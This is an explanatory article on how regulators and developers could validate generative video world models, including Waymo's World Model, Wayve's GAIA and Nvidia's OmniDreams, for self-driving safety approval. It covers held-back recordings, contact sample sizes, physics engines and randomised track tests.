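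Developers want generated video mainly for events that are too rare or dangerous to record, so they have little real footage to compare it with. Validating parts of the simulation separately can help. For an encounter with an elephant, a developer could check the generated camera images against photographs of a life-size model and the braking against track tests. It would still have to justify its assumptions about how the elephant behaves.

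### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that it built by training Google DeepMind's Genie 3 further for driving. The simulator generates camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses. In the demonstrations, the cars encounter a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a lorry stuck across the road.

Engineers can control the generated video by using driving inputs to choose the car's route, the scene layout to set the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users, and text to change the weather or time of day or describe an entirely new scene. For the merge, an engineer could use a driving input to make the taxi go first, then use the scene layout to make the truck driver brake in one run and keep his speed in another. This would show how the taxi copes with each reaction, but not how likely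 each one is.

In Waymo's demonstration of "counterfactual driving", the car takes a different route from the recorded one. The company claims that its model stays realistic and consistent where reconstructions of the street break down. Waymo supports this claim, which is about how the video looks, with example clips. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

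In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) went further and described closed-loop simulation as "mimicking real-world cause and effect", with traffic that reacts naturally to the car. The passage links to the World Model but gives no measurements, though Waymo may well have them. In 2020 Waymo described checking its simulated car's braking against track tests. In *Drive&Gen*, its researchers tested whether a planner behaves similarly on real and generated footage, but they used a different generator. An outsider can't tell how the World Model would do on either test.

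Checking the generated lidar data would be a good place to start. Waymo says the model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of everything its car would have sensed. Waymo could test this by mounting a dashcam on one of its own cars, generating lidar data from the video alone, and comparing it with what the car's lidar measured. The comparison matters because lidar normally gives the driving software very precise distances. If the simulation places a truck a metre too far away, the software will probably treat that distance as accurate.

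A regulator would also need to know which version of the model produced each result. Waymo uses a more efficient variant for long scenes and large numbers of runs, and good results from the full model would not automatically apply to it. Waymo would also have to validate its AI "Critic", which looks for bad driving both on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It could easily compare the Critic's judgments with those of trained people on real drives, but it would have to repeat the comparison on generated drives.

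#### Floods and road works

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show that a developer's ability to generate a scene is weak evidence that its vehicles can handle it. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese technology press article about world models and road works, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. The company had shown a generated flood three months earlier. In June it recalled 3,871 robotaxis because some might enter closed construction zones on fast roads and keep driving at speed.

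The article rightly warns against blaming the world model. Waymo may not have tested those situations in it, or it may have worked and the engineers may have missed the problem. The article adds that a car can enter a construction zone because it fails to recognise the closure or because it gives priority to avoiding another danger. Waymo could usefully test the world model by recreating the recorded incidents behind the recalls with the old software and checking whether the software makes the same mistakes for the same reasons, as long as the world model had not been trained on those incidents.

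### Wayve and Nvidia

The British driving-software company Wayve has developed a series of video models called GAIA. GAIA-2, from 2025, generates matching video for several cameras and lets the tester set the car's actions, the positions of other road users and conditions such as the weather. These controls resemble Waymo's, but GAIA-2 doesn't generate lidar. In its technical report, Wayve evaluates the quality of the video and whether road users appear where the tester placed them. The check on positions is useful to a regulator because the right answer is known, though it doesn't cover how drivers would behave. In December 2025, Wayve presented a successor, GAIA-3, as a tool for evaluating driving software.

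Nvidia has published more evidence of the kind a regulator would need. A regulator could limit the length of a test based on Nvidia's measurements of how OmniDreams's images drift. Nvidia's comparison of policy rankings is less useful for an approval because it doesn't include real drives.

### Recordings the model has never seen

A developer can partly validate a video generator by testing it on recorded events held back from training. The developer gives the generator the start of each event and the car's real actions, has it generate the rest, and compares the timing of braking, the smallest gap and the outcome with those in the recording. The developer should hold back entire drives, because neighbouring clips from the same drive are nearly identical.

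The number of real contacts needed follows from the same calculation as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a generator misses at most 10% of real contacts, a developer would have to test it on 29 contacts and find that it reproduces all of them. To show that it misses at most 1%, the developer would need the same result on 299.

Waymo's early Arizona data contained 18 real contacts in 6.1 million miles. At that rate, 299 contacts would take about 100 million miles, and Waymo is one of the few companies to have driven that far. Any one kind of contact is much rarer. If one in 100 happened when a truck joined from a ramp, even 200 million miles would produce only about six.

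Reproducing every contact is also too strict a test when the outcome depended on hidden state, such as whether a truck driver looked. For such events, the developer has to compare how often contact occurs across many similar scenes. The comparison must include drives without contact, because otherwise a generator that always showed a crash would pass.

Held-back recordings cover only actions the car took, whereas a what-if test uses one it did not take. A developer could come closer to a what-if test by leaving a whole type of action, such as hard braking near ramps, out of the training data and then testing the model on recordings of it. If the predictions are accurate for several types of action left out this way, a regulator has more reason to trust them for an action that nobody recorded.

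### Letting a physics engine decide

Another solution is to have a physics engine compute where the taxi and the truck go and whether they touch, and to use the video generator only to render what the cameras would see. The regulator can then verify the physics in the usual way and treat the generator as a camera model, which the EU rules allow manufacturers to validate separately. Uncertainty also becomes manageable, because the engineer can rerun the merge with friction values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and know that the stopping distances differ because of the friction.

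Nvidia's combination of OmniDreams with AlpaSim already has roughly this structure. Companies are pursuing related ideas for robots. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the technology of SceniX, a company World Labs acquired in July. The technology turns a real robot task into many controllable simulations for training and testing.

The developer still has to show that the generator draws the truck at the distance the engine has calculated. One way to check this is to run a distance-measuring program on real and generated images. If the program is typically wrong by 30 centimetres on real images and by two metres on generated ones, the generator isn't accurate enough for close merges.

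This division also gives up some of what makes video generators attractive. A generator can draw a tornado from a short description, but a physics engine needs someone to supply the wind forces on the car. The developer still needs a validated model of how the truck driver behaves.

### Choosing what to test on a track

If a developer uses generated video only to find scenes worth staging on a test track, the regulator can be less strict, because the evidence of safety then comes from the track tests. Under the EU rules, the low influence of the simulated results would be a reason for a lighter assessment.

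The simulator needs a full assessment if the developer uses its videos to decide what not to stage. Suppose the developer generates 1,000 merges, tests the 50 that look dangerous and argues that the other 950 need no testing. The simulator's output is then the only evidence for those 950 scenes.

A regulator could do part of that assessment with track tests. The developer would hand over its predictions for all 1,000 scenes before the regulator picked some at random, including many that the videos showed as safe, and had them staged. The developer could not prepare the simulator for the chosen scenes because it would not know which they were. Both the EU and UN rules let authorities ask for extra physical tests. For the merge, a track can provide a soft dummy truck that pulls out on command. This would test the generated images and the taxi's braking, but not the truck driver's decision.
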